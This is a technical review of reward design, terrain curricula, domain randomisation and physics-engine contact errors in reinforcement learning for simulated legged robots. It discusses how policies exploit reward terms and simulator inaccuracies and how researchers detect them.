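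Modular rewards make it easy to add a badly designed term. An example in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* divides forward speed by motor power plus 0.01, which prevents division by zero. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second on 100 watts earns about 0.01. A robot that topples forward at 0.5 metres per second with its motors almost limp, using 1 watt, earns about 0.5, fifty times as much. The example also clips negative values, but that makes no difference here. Subtracting a small multiple of the power, instead of dividing by it, would avoid this particular problem.

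Good penalties may also matter less for hardware than one would expect from how many are used. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, a robot developer's account of its own humanoid legs, reports that changing the reward did not make the walking policy deployable. Deployment required more accurate models of the motors and timing, and observations closer to those on the robot. Menlo gives no controlled comparison, but a penalty on simulated torque is useful only if the simulated torque resembles the real torque.

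### The same reward with two algorithms

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found in *FastTD3* that an algorithm can maximise the reward without producing a good walk, so the penalties do not fully describe good walking. FastTD3 is a fast version of an older algorithm, TD3, which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The team trained Unitree's G1 humanoid in *MuJoCo Playground* with both algorithms and two versions of the reward.

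| Reward | Gait with PPO | Gait with FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Playground's original, tuned for PPO | Natural walk | Abrupt arm movements, unfit for the robot |
| Retuned for FastTD3, with stronger penalties | Walks too slowly, and trains slowly | Smooth, stable walk |

The stronger penalties that reduced FastTD3's arm movements made PPO so cautious that its gait was unusable too. Seo and colleagues suggest that existing rewards reflect the algorithm used to tune them. A designer working with PPO stops adding penalties once PPO walks well, so any unwanted motion that PPO did not learn stays unpenalized, and another algorithm may learn it.

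The comparison doesn't establish the cause, because Seo and colleagues don't report the returns for the four gaits. If FastTD3 earned more than PPO on the original reward despite its jerking arms, the reward ranked the gaits wrongly and this was a reward exploit. If it earned less, FastTD3 hadn't finished optimising, and a better optimiser might have found the natural walk. Seo and colleagues remark that episode return may not capture how useful a policy is, which suggests the first explanation. The evidence is also only visual, with no measurement of jerkiness or count of runs.

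The penalty weights are a poor specification of natural walking when separated from the training method. They are closer to a correction for one algorithm's tendencies. This also affects benchmark scores, because Seo and colleagues kept the rewards tuned for PPO in all their other simulated experiments. FastTD3's fast learning curves in *MuJoCo Playground* therefore measure progress on PPO-tuned rewards, and at least one of these, the G1 reward, led FastTD3 to a gait that was unfit for deployment.

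The mismatch can be avoided. In their later paper on 15-minute training, Seo and colleagues used nearly the same reward, with fewer than 10 terms, for PPO, FastTD3 and FastSAC, on both the G1 and Booster's T1 humanoid. They had also introduced the rising penalties, reduced FastTD3's random exploration and trained with mirrored data to encourage a symmetrical gait. Any of these changes might have removed the jerking arms, but the paper doesn't separate their effects. Instead of total reward, its learning curves plot how well the robots track the commanded linear speed, which is easier to interpret.

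*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) offers further evidence that a policy can earn a high return with a poor gait. In its experiments, language models wrote and revised reward code, and the policies trained with that code were scored on the benchmarks' own rewards. Of 67 policies for HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written controllers that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. The backward hop suggests that the walking task measures speed along a fixed axis of the world, since the hop would earn little if speed were measured along the robot's own forward axis. There were only two raters, both authors of the paper, but they were confident in all their naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench. Like human designers, the models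 mostly wrote rewards as weighted sums, and in later rounds they mainly changed the weights.

### Potential-based rewards

Designers often add terms that should only help the agent learn, such as a reward for an upright torso, and then find that the agent cares more about those terms than about the task. Potential-based rewards avoid this by paying for improvement. The designer chooses a function Φ of the robot's state, such as a score for posture, and adds

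F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the algorithm reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. Ignoring discounting for a moment, a robot that raises its posture score from 0.4 to 0.9 earns 0.5 once. It earns nothing more for staying upright, and it loses the 0.5 again if it sinks back. An ordinary posture reward would pay 0.9 on every step. Over a whole run the potential terms cancel except at the start and the end, so in theory they leave the best policy unchanged.

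In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simulated MIT Humanoid that had to run at commanded speeds. They fixed the arms and used PPO to train policies for the 10 leg joints, with 4,096 robots in Isaac Gym. All policies shared a baseline reward for velocity tracking, with penalties for torque, jerky commands, approaching the robot's limits and falling. Two extensions added terms for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres and symmetrical, straight legs, one as ordinary rewards and the other as potentials. The team trained each of the three versions ten times and compared the policies on the baseline reward alone.

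| | Baseline only | Ordinary shaping | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the baseline reward | middle | slightly lower | slightly higher |
| Variance between runs at the end | 2.03 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| Gait | legs turned inward, often falls in fast turns | legs straight | legs straight |
| Average body height | – | 0.596 m | 0.639 m |

Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally, contrary to earlier results on simpler problems. Its main advantage was that the weights hardly mattered. When Jeon and colleagues varied each shaping term's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potential-based policies performed about the same. With ordinary shaping, large weights led the robot to satisfy the extra term at the expense of running. The reward for an upright torso did the most harm, since a running body naturally sways and leans.

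Part of this robustness may have a simpler explanation. Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the potential terms because discounting there made training unstable, while PPO itself discounted at 0.99. They acknowledge that this gives up the theoretical guarantee. The discounted sum of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) then works out as

−Φ(s₀) + 0.01 × (Φ(s₁) + 0.99Φ(s₂) + 0.99²Φ(s₃) + …)

where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change the first part. The second part is an ordinary posture reward at one hundredth of the weight. The torso term had a weight of 1 as a potential and 5 as an ordinary reward, so even at ten times its tuned weight, the potential version favoured an upright torso only a fiftieth as strongly as the ordinary version did at its tuned weight. The ordinary terms might look just as robust at weights that low, though they might also do less to guide early learning.

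The method can't replace most of the penalties in legged_gym. A potential depends on the robot's state, whereas torque and action-rate penalties depend on what the policy commands, and Jeon and colleagues kept those as ordinary penalties. More fundamentally, a designer adds a smoothness penalty because the best policy without it would be too rough, and a term that leaves the best policy unchanged can't fix that. Potentials are suited to correcting bad habits that the agent picks up early and would abandon if it learned better. The inward-turned legs seem to have been one of these habits, as they probably helped the robot avoid falling early in training but hurt it in fast turns.

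### Limits in place of penalties

A policy trained on a weighted sum of reward terms can exceed any limit if it gains enough elsewhere. *CaT* (2024), short for "constraints as terminations", objects that the usual legged rewards produce a compromise among a dozen terms, with no guarantee that the policy respects a torque or joint limit in every situation. It instead treats a violation as a termination. The designer then has to state a limit in physical units, which is easier to justify than a weight that trades newton-metres against metres per second.

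More recent training frameworks can end an episode when the robot exceeds certain limits or makes disallowed contact. *MuJoCo Playground* does so when the robot's power exceeds a cut-off. It used a 400-watt cut-off to train the Go1 robot to get up, and lowered the cut-off in steps from 400 to 200 watts to train it to stand on two legs. Starting at 200 might have ended nearly every early episode before the robot learned anything. mjlab can end episodes when the robot violates a joint limit or touches the ground with the wrong part of its body. In the 15-minute training, Seo and colleagues also end the episode if anything other than a foot touches the ground, whereas legged_gym applied a small penalty for knee contact.

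Seo and colleagues also limit the commands. The policy can't set a joint's target further from the default pose than that joint's limit. This rules out absurd targets without adding a reward term, but it also restricts torque because the motors are position-controlled. Seo and colleagues advise removing the bounds if the robot can't produce enough force. Their own training eventually became stable enough to work without them.

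Termination deters an agent only if continuing would earn a positive return. In the example with heavy penalties, where every behaviour has a negative return, a power cut-off would give the robot another way to end the episode quickly. Limits of this kind therefore work best with rewards that can't go below zero, which is a better argument for clipping than the one about falls. The policy also learns to avoid violations in the situations it met during training, but it can still draw 300 watts on the real robot unless the hardware has a separate cut-off.

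## Terrain curricula and randomised training conditions

A policy trained on a single flat floor can come to depend on any property of that floor, including errors in how the simulator computes contact with it. Researchers who train legged robots on GPUs vary the training conditions. A terrain curriculum moves each simulated robot to harder or easier ground according to its progress. Domain randomisation draws properties such as friction and mass at random, so the robots train under slightly different physics. Rudin and colleagues used a curriculum because they found that the policy had to start on easier ground, and they randomised conditions to help it transfer to a real robot; they didn't introduce either method as a defence against exploits.

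### The legged_gym curriculum

The simulated world is a grid of 8-metre squares of five types: flat ground, slopes, random roughness, discrete obstacles and stairs. Slopes range from 0 to 25 degrees, and the steps of stairs and obstacles from 5 to 20 cm. Each robot has a terrain type and a level. It starts at the centre of a square with a random heading and speed to follow, and an episode lasts up to 20 seconds. The next episode's level depends on how far the robot got:

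- If it walked past the border of its square, it moves up a level.
- If it covered less than half the distance that its commanded speed required, it moves down a level.
- If neither applies, it stays where it is.
- If it solved the highest level, it restarts at a random level, so that the policy doesn't forget how to walk on easier ground.

For example, a robot might train on stairs with ten evenly spaced levels, numbered 0 to 9. In each episode it is told to walk at 0.3 metres per second straight towards one edge, which is 4 metres away. The command requires it to cover 6 metres, and it moves down a level if it covers less than 3.

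| Episode | Level | Step height | Distance | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 cm | 5.4 m | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.7 cm | 3.4 m | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 11.7 cm | 1.2 m | 3 |

At commanded speeds above 0.4 metres per second, the rules for moving up and down overlap. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second should cover 20 metres, so if it covers 6, it has both crossed the border and fallen short of half the distance. Rudin and colleagues don't say which rule then applies. If moving up takes priority, the robot needs to average only 0.2 metres per second, a fifth of its commanded speed. A robot that perfectly follows a very slow command, such as 0.15 metres per second, can't move up because it covers only 3 metres.

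*Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) still uses the rule, with ten levels, and mjlab's *Curriculum* describes a version that also compares the distance travelled and moves robots from the top level to a random one.

### Why a narrow trick stops paying

In legged_gym, each robot has its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. Every 10 seconds, a push changes its velocity by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. Its sensor readings are noisy, with errors of up to 10 cm in ground height. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) also scaled the masses of the four-legged Unitree Go1's body parts by factors from 0.8 to 1.3.

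Suppose a dragging gait benefits from a contact error that appears only when friction is between 0.8 and 0.9. An honest gait earns 100 points at any friction, while the trick earns 150 inside that band and 80 outside it, where the feet slip. If every robot trains at 0.85, the trick wins by 50 points. If friction varies evenly from 0.5 to 1.25, only 13 per cent of the robots fall inside the band, and the trick averages 89 points. In general, a trick that gains g points in a fraction p of the conditions and loses l points in the others pays only if

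pg > (1 − p)l

Randomisation therefore discourages tricks that reduce reward when they fail. If the dragging gait did no worse than a normal gait outside the friction band, it would still be the better policy. A policy that could estimate friction from foot slip might also use the trick only where it worked.

Pushes and sensor noise reduce the value of tricks that need exact timing or an exact posture. Uneven ground changes the height and angle at which a foot lands. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains legged robots to imitate human motion, reports that some policies held the ankle too stiffly. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unexpected angle. The developers added random roughness to the training terrain in response. The stiff ankle suited the training floor but was not necessarily a physics exploit, since the paper mentions no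 simulator error.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives preventing simulator exploits as a reason to randomise physics. This reasoning is sound for exploits that work only under a narrow range of physics settings, but no study appears to have counted exploits with and without randomisation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, warns that narrow randomisation ranges may miss the real robot's dynamics, while very broad ones can make the policy overcautious or unstable.

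### Errors that every condition shares

Randomisation can't remove the advantage of exploiting a simulator error that is the same in every condition. All 4,096 robots in legged_gym have the same time step, contact solver and motor model. To save computation, Rudin and colleagues also kept contact shapes only for the feet, shanks, knees and base. If a policy benefited from passing another part of the leg through the edge of a stair, it would benefit at every terrain level and friction setting.

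*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that exploited the simulator despite varied training. Kordos and colleagues trained Unitree's Go2 on a terrain curriculum with friction between 0.5 and 1.25. One variant had a penalty on mechanical power but no limits on torque, joint speed or joint acceleration. It reached an average terrain level of 2.5, which they attribute to exploiting simulator inaccuracies, and it broke its most frequently violated limit in 53 per cent of control steps. With the limits in place, the policy reached an average level of 3.11 and broke its most frequently violated limit in 0.5 per cent of steps.

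Kordos and colleagues don't identify the inaccuracies. A model exploit may have been part of the problem, because the simulated motors seem to have been too strong. In another variant, which penalised violations instead of ending episodes, torque exceeded the 20 N m limit by up to 37.8 N m. MotrixSim's model of the same robot limits torque to 24 N m.

The same experiments contain a less obvious shared error. A third variant, which had the limits but no power penalty, reached the highest terrain level of all but did much worse than the full method on the real robot.

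| | No power penalty | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Average terrain level in training | 3.72 | 3.11 |
| Real robot, flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real robot, ramp up and 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real robot, 10 cm and 20 cm platforms, then ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Speed error in simulation, without delay | 0.17 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| Speed error in simulation, with 20 ms delay | 0.47 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

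Without the power penalty, the robot bounded and had all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which left little margin for timing errors. Neither policy was trained with the added delay. The delay test supports the explanation that bounding depended on motors responding promptly, but it included only five trials per course. Randomising the delay during training might have discouraged bounding, but designers can randomise only the errors they already suspect.

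Dowdy and Chagas Vaz similarly found that their policies transferred poorly until they replaced the simple motor model with a neural network trained on recordings from the real robot. The final policy kept the Go1 from falling after three increasingly hard kicks. Varying friction and mass is unlikely to make up for a motor model that is wrong in the same way for every robot.

### Results from 2021 and 2026

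Rudin and colleagues tested their finished policy in simulation at a forward command of 0.75 metres per second. A trial succeeded if the robot crossed the terrain without its base touching anything. The robot succeeded nearly every time on stairs with steps up to 20 cm, the hardest it had trained on. Its success rate on discrete obstacles fell steadily as they grew taller, partly because a raised block next to a sunken one makes a step of twice the stated height. The robot couldn't climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, but it sometimes got down them by sliding.

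The real ANYmal climbed and descended stairs and handled obstacles. But its map of the ground was much less accurate than the simulated one, especially at higher speeds, so the team limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, reached 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel with a newer ANYmal. They combined five ranges of forward speed, six of turning speed, five terrain types and four difficulty levels into 600 tasks. Tasks such as walking slowly up stairs and running on gravel are hard to rank by difficulty, so they dropped the fixed order of levels. Their method measures how much the average reward on each task has changed since the last evaluation and assigns more robots to the tasks with the largest gains.

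The policy succeeded on 80 per cent of the tasks within 1,500 training cycles. Success required staying upright for more than 900 steps with an error below 30 per cent in both forward and turning speed. Every step after a fall counts as 100 per cent error, so a robot that tracks its command with 10 per cent error but falls at step 600 of 1,000 has an overall error of 46 per cent.

Li and colleagues also compared rewards across methods, but only on the tasks their own method had mastered by the end, which favours it. The success rate over all 600 tasks is a fairer comparison. They did not test legged_gym's rule for moving up and down, so the results don't show how much better the new method is than that rule.

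Choosing tasks by gains in reward could also reinforce an exploit. If some robots found a trick that suddenly raised their reward, the method would count this as learning and assign more robots to that task. This is an inference from the formula, and Li and colleagues report no such case.

### How progress rules can mislead

A policy earns no reward for moving up a level, so it has no direct incentive to cheat the curriculum. But a poor rule for changing levels can put robots on terrain of the wrong difficulty and lead researchers to overestimate what a policy can do.

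Distance from the start is a crude measure of walking. The published legged_gym rule for moving up has no condition on posture, direction or falling, so a robot that lurches 4.5 metres in the wrong direction and then falls still moves up. A robot that walks well can also fail the test. Suppose it is commanded to walk at 1 metre per second while turning at 0.78 radians per second, the fastest turn in the training of Kordos and colleagues. If it follows the command perfectly, it walks in a circle 2.6 metres across, never reaches the border and moves down. Rudin and colleagues avoid this by commanding a heading, which makes the robot walk straight once it has turned.

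*PGTT* (2025), a method for walking over uneven terrain, notes that it is hard to determine when a robot has completed a level, and uses velocity tracking instead of distance. *TactileStep* (2026), which trains humanoids with touch sensors in their soles, also uses velocity tracking, on a grid of ten levels. Tracking rules can still promote a robot that does not walk. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), training gets harder if the robot stays up and its average speed error is below 0.4 metres per second, so a robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.3 metres per second passes. This does little harm if most commands are faster, because the same robot will fail those and move back down.

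Rules based on streaks can place robots at levels above their ability. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) moves a robot up a level after three successes in a row and down after five failures in a row, to keep it on harder stairs while successes are still rare. If attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds half the time has an 82 per cent chance of moving up before it moves down, and one that succeeds 40 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance. This may be good for training, but it makes the level a poor measure of reliability.

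The average level can fall as a policy improves. With ten levels and the legged_gym rule, a policy that solves every level has an average level of 6, because robots that pass the top level restart at a random level and climb again. A policy that solves level 7 but always fails at level 8 has an average of 7.5, because its robots alternate between those two levels. Kordos and colleagues, who compare their variants partly by level, caution that level is an internal progress statistic and that the same level has different obstacles on different terrain types.

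### Comparing scores when the difficulty moves

Reward curves have a similar problem. In this invented example, policy B is better than policy A on both kinds of ground:

| | Reward on level 1 | Reward on level 6 | Level where its robots train | Reward on the training curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 25 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Policy B | 27 | 20 | 6 | 20 |

With a terrain curriculum, a policy can look better on the training curve because it never left easy ground. Rudin and colleagues therefore removed the curriculum when they compared different numbers of parallel robots by total reward. They also lowered the stairs and obstacles, and trained on the full range of difficulty from the start.

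Sometimes the reward formula changes as well. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* uses one coefficient to scale both the randomisation ranges and the penalty terms, so a policy that makes no progress trains with less disturbance and smaller penalties, both of which could make its reward look high. *MuJoCo Playground* trains its walking tasks on flat ground first and then on rough terrain with a wider range of commands, without gradual levels. Rewards from the two stages aren't comparable either.

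A benchmark should test every policy on the same terrain, with the same commands, starting poses and disturbances. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) trains each policy on two obstacles in a row and tests it on seven, all at maximum difficulty. It runs 500 trials per policy and records the share of the course the robot covers. Testing at several fixed difficulties, as Rudin and colleagues did, gives more information because two policies that fail on the hardest course may differ a lot on easier ones.

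A fixed course in the same simulator still has the same physics errors, and may have the same kinds of stairs and slopes as the training terrain. *FCTS* (2026), which generates new terrain from a policy's failures, argues that hand-designed terrain families are what limits current policies, and shows that policies trained on standard curricula stop early on a reconstruction of real ground. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) trains directly on irregular terrain, using a learned estimate of how difficult each path is for the current policy. It reports a 56.3 per cent improvement in success rate over training without a curriculum.

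## Contact and solver errors that remain in newer simulators

Randomising friction and varying terrain can't remove an error that affects every simulated robot. Many of the errors that could help a walking robot arise where its feet meet the ground, because physics engines only approximate contact. Versions built for GPU training often use even rougher approximations to save time.

### How an engine computes contact

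At each time step, the engine checks for shapes that touch or overlap. Checking every pair closely would be slow, so a quick filter called the broad phase discards pairs that are far apart. A slower calculation then finds the contact points, directions and depths for the remaining pairs.

The contact solver turns these into forces. In a perfectly rigid model, a contact can have a gap or a force, but not both. Working out which applies is very hard when there are many contacts with friction. MuJoCo avoids this difficulty by making contacts slightly soft, which turns the task into a convex optimisation problem that standard methods solve reliably. But softened contacts no longer strictly prevent bodies from penetrating each other, according to *Contact and Collision*, part of the manual for the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth.

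Genesis, a robotics engine that follows MuJoCo's conventions for these settings, shows how the softness works. In Genesis' *Rigid constraint model*, the solver aims for the acceleration

a = −bφ̇ − kφ

where φ is the depth of the overlap and φ̇ is the rate at which it is growing. The values of b and k come from a damping ratio and a time constant T, which is roughly the time the engine takes to push the bodies apart. If T is 0.02 seconds and the damping is just strong enough to prevent a bounce, then k = 1/T² = 2,500 and b = 2/T = 100. A foot that is 1 cm deep and still sinking at 0.5 metres per second gets a push out of the ground of 75 metres per second squared.

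In the standard friction model, a foot starts to slip when the sideways force in any direction exceeds the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. These limits form a cone, which many engines approximate with a four-sided pyramid. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes a pyramid built from four constraints per contact. The pyramid fits inside the cone, so a foot has full grip along two perpendicular axes but only 71 per cent diagonally. With a coefficient of 0.8 and a load of 100 N, the foot slips at 80 N along an axis and at 57 N on the diagonal. A robot could get more grip by turning so that its feet push along an axis, but never more than the cone allows.

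The solver starts from a guess at the forces and refines it until the error is small or it reaches an iteration limit. If the limit is too low, the engine moves the bodies with forces that don't quite satisfy its equations.

### A fast foot and a long time step

A long time step can add energy to a landing. In a simplified example, a 1 kg foot hits the ground at 5 metres per second, and the ground acts as an undamped spring that pushes back with 15,000 N per metre of depth. Calculated exactly, the foot sinks 4.1 cm and leaves at 5 metres per second after about 26 milliseconds. An engine with HalfCheetah's time step of 0.01 seconds computes the force only two or three times during the contact, so the foot can leave faster than it arrived.

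If the foot reaches the surface exactly at one of these checks, it is 5 cm deep by the next, which is deeper than the spring should allow. The engine applies the spring force at that depth, 750 N, for a full step, which changes the foot's velocity from 5 metres per second downward to 2.5 upward. At the following check the foot is still 2.5 cm deep, so the engine applies 375 N for another step, and the foot leaves at 6.25 metres per second. Its energy has risen from 12.5 to 19.5 joules.

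| | 0.01 s steps, foot lands at a check | 0.01 s steps, foot lands midway between checks | 0.001 s steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth when the engine first detects contact | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | up to 0.5 cm |
| Speed on leaving the ground | 6.25 m/s | 4.38 m/s | 4.99 to 5.01 m/s |
| Change in energy | +56% | −23% | within 0.4% |

Whether the foot gains or loses energy depends on when it lands relative to the simulator's time steps. Agents influence that timing, so training could favour strides in which the foot tends to land when it would gain energy.

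Soft, damped contact usually prevents this. With the Genesis formula and the values above, the foot that is 5 cm deep is rising at only 1.25 metres per second after one time step, and it slows as it nears the surface. But this protection requires a time constant that is long enough relative to the time step. If the step were doubled to 0.02 seconds with the same contact settings, the foot would be 10 cm deep at the first check and leave at 10 metres per second, with four times the energy it had on landing. An engine can guard against this by refusing any time constant shorter than two steps.

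### What GPU training gives up for speed

GPUs work best when thousands of simulations perform the same operations in lockstep. Contacts are hard to compute this way because the number of touching bodies keeps changing. MJX, the version of MuJoCo used in *MuJoCo Playground*, has a simpler broad phase than ordinary MuJoCo because accelerators run branching code poorly, according to the documentation for MuJoCo 3.1.3. *MuJoCo Playground* reports that MJX's computing time for contacts grows with the number of possible contacts rather than the number that occur. Designers who want fast training therefore have a strong reason to rule out contacts in advance.

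They also cut solver iterations. MuJoCo's default limit is 100, according to Newton, a physics engine that can use MuJoCo's solver. The table shows the changes *MuJoCo Playground* lists for its versions of the Control Suite's bodies.

| Body | Solver iterations | Maximum contact points | Maximum pairs of shapes | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 4 | 6 | 4 | no change listed |
| Hopper | 4 | 6 | 2 | no change listed |
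| Walker | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.005 s |
| Humanoid | no change listed | 8 | 8 | 0.005 s |
| Fish | 2 | contacts off | contacts off | no change listed |

The solver can stop as soon as it has converged, so lowering the iteration limit from 100 to 4 doesn't necessarily make it 25 times less accurate. If two iterations are enough for a walker with one foot on the ground, the lower limit changes nothing. Errors are more likely in complicated moments, such as a fall with several limbs touching the floor, and designers are least likely to look at those moments. According to MuJoCo's guidance for MuJoCo Warp, a newer GPU version of the engine, setting the limit too low can prevent the solver from converging and make the simulation inaccurate or unstable.

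The limits on contact points could matter for the humanoid, because Control Suite episodes continue after a fall. A rounded limb lying flat typically touches the floor at two points, so eight points cover four limbs, but a humanoid on its back may have its torso, both arms and both legs on the floor. Any contacts beyond the limit presumably produce no force, so part of the body could sink into the ground while the agent learns to get up.

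The most drastic way to speed up contact computation is to remove collision shapes. In *MuJoCo Playground*'s tasks for following speed commands, only the feet collide, and an episode ends early only if the robot turns upside down. Nothing in the contact computation stops a knee from passing through the floor, so the reward has to discourage such poses. The get-up and handstand tasks use simple collision shapes for the whole body, since a robot can't push itself up with a part that doesn't collide. On the same GPU, training for the Go1 robot ran at about 417,000 steps per second in the speed-command task on flat ground and 96,000 in the get-up task. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the gap gives a rough idea of how much full-body contact slows training.

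Sferrazza and colleagues also left out some of the humanoid's many collision shapes when they trained HumanoidBench's reaching policies, because they found that including all of them removed most of the benefit of running thousands of simulations in parallel. As a result, an arm could swing through the robot's own torso or any object in its way during training.

MuJoCo Warp lacks some of MJX's restrictions, but users must still set limits in advance on the number of contacts and constraints in each simulated world, according to MuJoCo. The right limits depend on the task and usually take trial and error to find. Isaac Lab's *MJWarp Solver* warns that setting the constraint limit too low may lead to missing constraints. The default in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_newton.physics.mjwarp_manager_cfg* is 300 per robot. At four constraints per contact, that would cover 75 contacts, or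 fewer if joint limits also count toward the total.

Users have run into these limits. In the user discussion *nefc and ncollison overflow (MJX + WARP)*, a humanoid researcher reports overflows after switching to the Warp version of the engine. Another user had seen the same problem in most of the rough-terrain tasks in *MuJoCo Playground*, and someone replied that version 3.4 should fix it. An overflow is a software failure. It would become an exploit only if a policy learned to create so many contacts that the simulator dropped one that was holding the policy back, and the discussion doesn't describe this.

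A solver that stops after two iterations will make much the same error whenever the robot returns to the same state, so a policy can come to rely on that error. Policies meant for real robots need to tolerate imperfect physics anyway, but this is a reasonable defence of stopping the solver early only when its errors vary unpredictably.

Some simplifications are now optional. The first release of MJX supported only the friction pyramid, according to MuJoCo, but Isaac Lab lets users of MuJoCo Warp choose between the pyramid and a smooth cone.

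### Reported exploits since 2018

Documented physics exploits in locomotion are surprisingly scarce. The table lists the nearest cases from earlier sections.

| Setting | Behaviour | Cause | Fix | Kind of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 prosthetics contest | Legs cross through each other | The simulator let the legs overlap | Penalty for crossed legs | Model exploit if the legs had no contact shapes, physics exploit if they did |
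| Batra's humanoid | Glides on its hips | The team had removed the rule on torso height | The usual height rule | Reward exploit |
| Go2 on rough terrain (Kordos and colleagues) | Climbs while breaking motor limits | Simulator inaccuracies, not identified | Limits on torque, joint speed and acceleration | Physics exploit, model exploit or both |
| Running in MSK-Bench | Ground force of six times body weight | Hard landing or contact error | Force penalty, with little effect | Unclear |

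Only Kordos and colleagues say that a walking policy benefited from the simulator's inaccuracies. The inaccuracies are unidentified, so nobody can check whether the limits removed them or only made them less useful to the policy.

Dharna and colleagues attribute the gliding humanoid to engine bugs. They also mention that a different search method produced a similar trick in 2015, when a six-legged robot flipped upside down to move quickly without using its feet. The similarity counts against their explanation, because when two methods produce the same kind of motion on different bodies, it is more likely that both teams scored movement in a way that allowed it. The confirmed contact exploit in their collection, the hide-and-seek ramp, doesn't involve walking.

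The papers that introduced the Control Suite, HumanoidBench, MuJoCo Playground and mjlab don't describe a specific contact error that a walking policy exploited. HumanoidBench discusses common failures on its high bar, door and hurdle tasks, but these are failures to explore or coordinate.

This doesn't show that these suites have no exploits. Developers who notice one during testing tend to change a setting and move on, and the only record may be a line in a repository's history. A small gain on every stride would also be almost impossible to notice, because the policy would look like a slightly better runner. Some safeguards may have been added in response to problems that nobody wrote up. For example, Zakka and colleagues penalize self-collision in mjlab's motion-imitation task to discourage body parts from passing into each other, but they don't say whether a policy had done so.

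### Simulations that hang

Simulator errors can also stop a run without helping any policy. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), an AI coding agent did most of the work of training DHAV1, a four-legged robot, in Isaac Lab. The agent ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds. Many of the experiments froze partway through on rough terrain, which the paper attributes to deadlocks in PhysX, the NVIDIA physics engine that computed the motion.

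The agent looked for the cause by elimination. Changing the curriculum, the starting positions and the engine's memory buffers didn't stop the hangs. Using fewer robots only delayed them. In the sixth round, a run on a mixture of slopes and random roughness finished, whereas runs on mixtures with boxes and stair-like shapes had repeatedly frozen. Khandelwal and Gupta therefore treat the boxes and stair-like shapes as the practical root cause.

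Boxes and stairs may well have made the hangs more frequent, but something else must have contributed, because even after the switch to smoother ground and fewer robots, only 30 to 50 per cent of experiments finished in some rounds. Round 11 was the first in which every experiment finished, and it had only four. Nobody traced the fault to a particular piece of code.

The hangs aren't exploits, because the policy gets no reward from a frozen run, but they did affect the result. The best policy had a speed error of 0.263 and reached the time limit in 97 per cent of episodes, but on terrain that the agent had chosen partly because it didn't crash the simulator. Those figures don't show how the robot would perform on stairs.

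A policy can benefit from crashing the simulation if the software handles the crash carelessly. mjlab resets a robot when its state contains infinite or undefined numbers. If the reward were negative on most steps, a policy that caused such a crash would escape further penalties, just as a policy can by falling over. Leaving crashed episodes out of an average could also raise a policy's score if the crashes tended to happen when it was doing badly. Counting crashes as failures avoids both problems.

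### Replaying a policy under different physics

The obvious way to look for a physics exploit is to run a trained policy, without further training, in a more accurate simulation. For HalfCheetah, this would mean reducing the physics time step from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds and holding each action for 50 steps instead of 5. The policy would still act every 0.05 seconds, so any change in its score would come from the physics. In the landing example, the smaller time step cuts the foot's exit speed from 6.25 to about 5 metres per second.

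Individual runs will diverge within a few strides even if nothing is wrong, because small differences in contact grow quickly, so researchers should compare average speed, falls and return over many runs. They also need a comparison policy, since any policy may lose a little when the physics changes. If one policy drops from 12,000 to 7,000 points and another only from 10,000 to 9,700, the first probably depends on something in the original simulation. More training at the accurate setting can help explain the drop. If the score recovers with the same gait, the policy was only finely tuned to the old physics. If the gait disappears, the policy probably relied on the error.

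Papers that check a policy in a second simulator rarely report the numbers needed to interpret the result. *MuJoCo Playground*'s deployment software can run the same policy in Gazebo, another robot simulator, to compare results before a hardware test, but the paper reports no Gazebo scores. *HumanoidBench* moves from MJX to ordinary MuJoCo, which is a real test with more contacts, and Sferrazza and colleagues say the transfer succeeded.

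The best-measured example for a legged robot is the delay test by Kordos and colleagues, which changed motor timing but not the contact solver. The delay nearly tripled the bounding policy's speed error but raised the full method's by little more than a third, so a simple test in simulation identified the policy that did worse on the real robot. Comparing two policies while changing one setting would also work for time steps and solver iterations.

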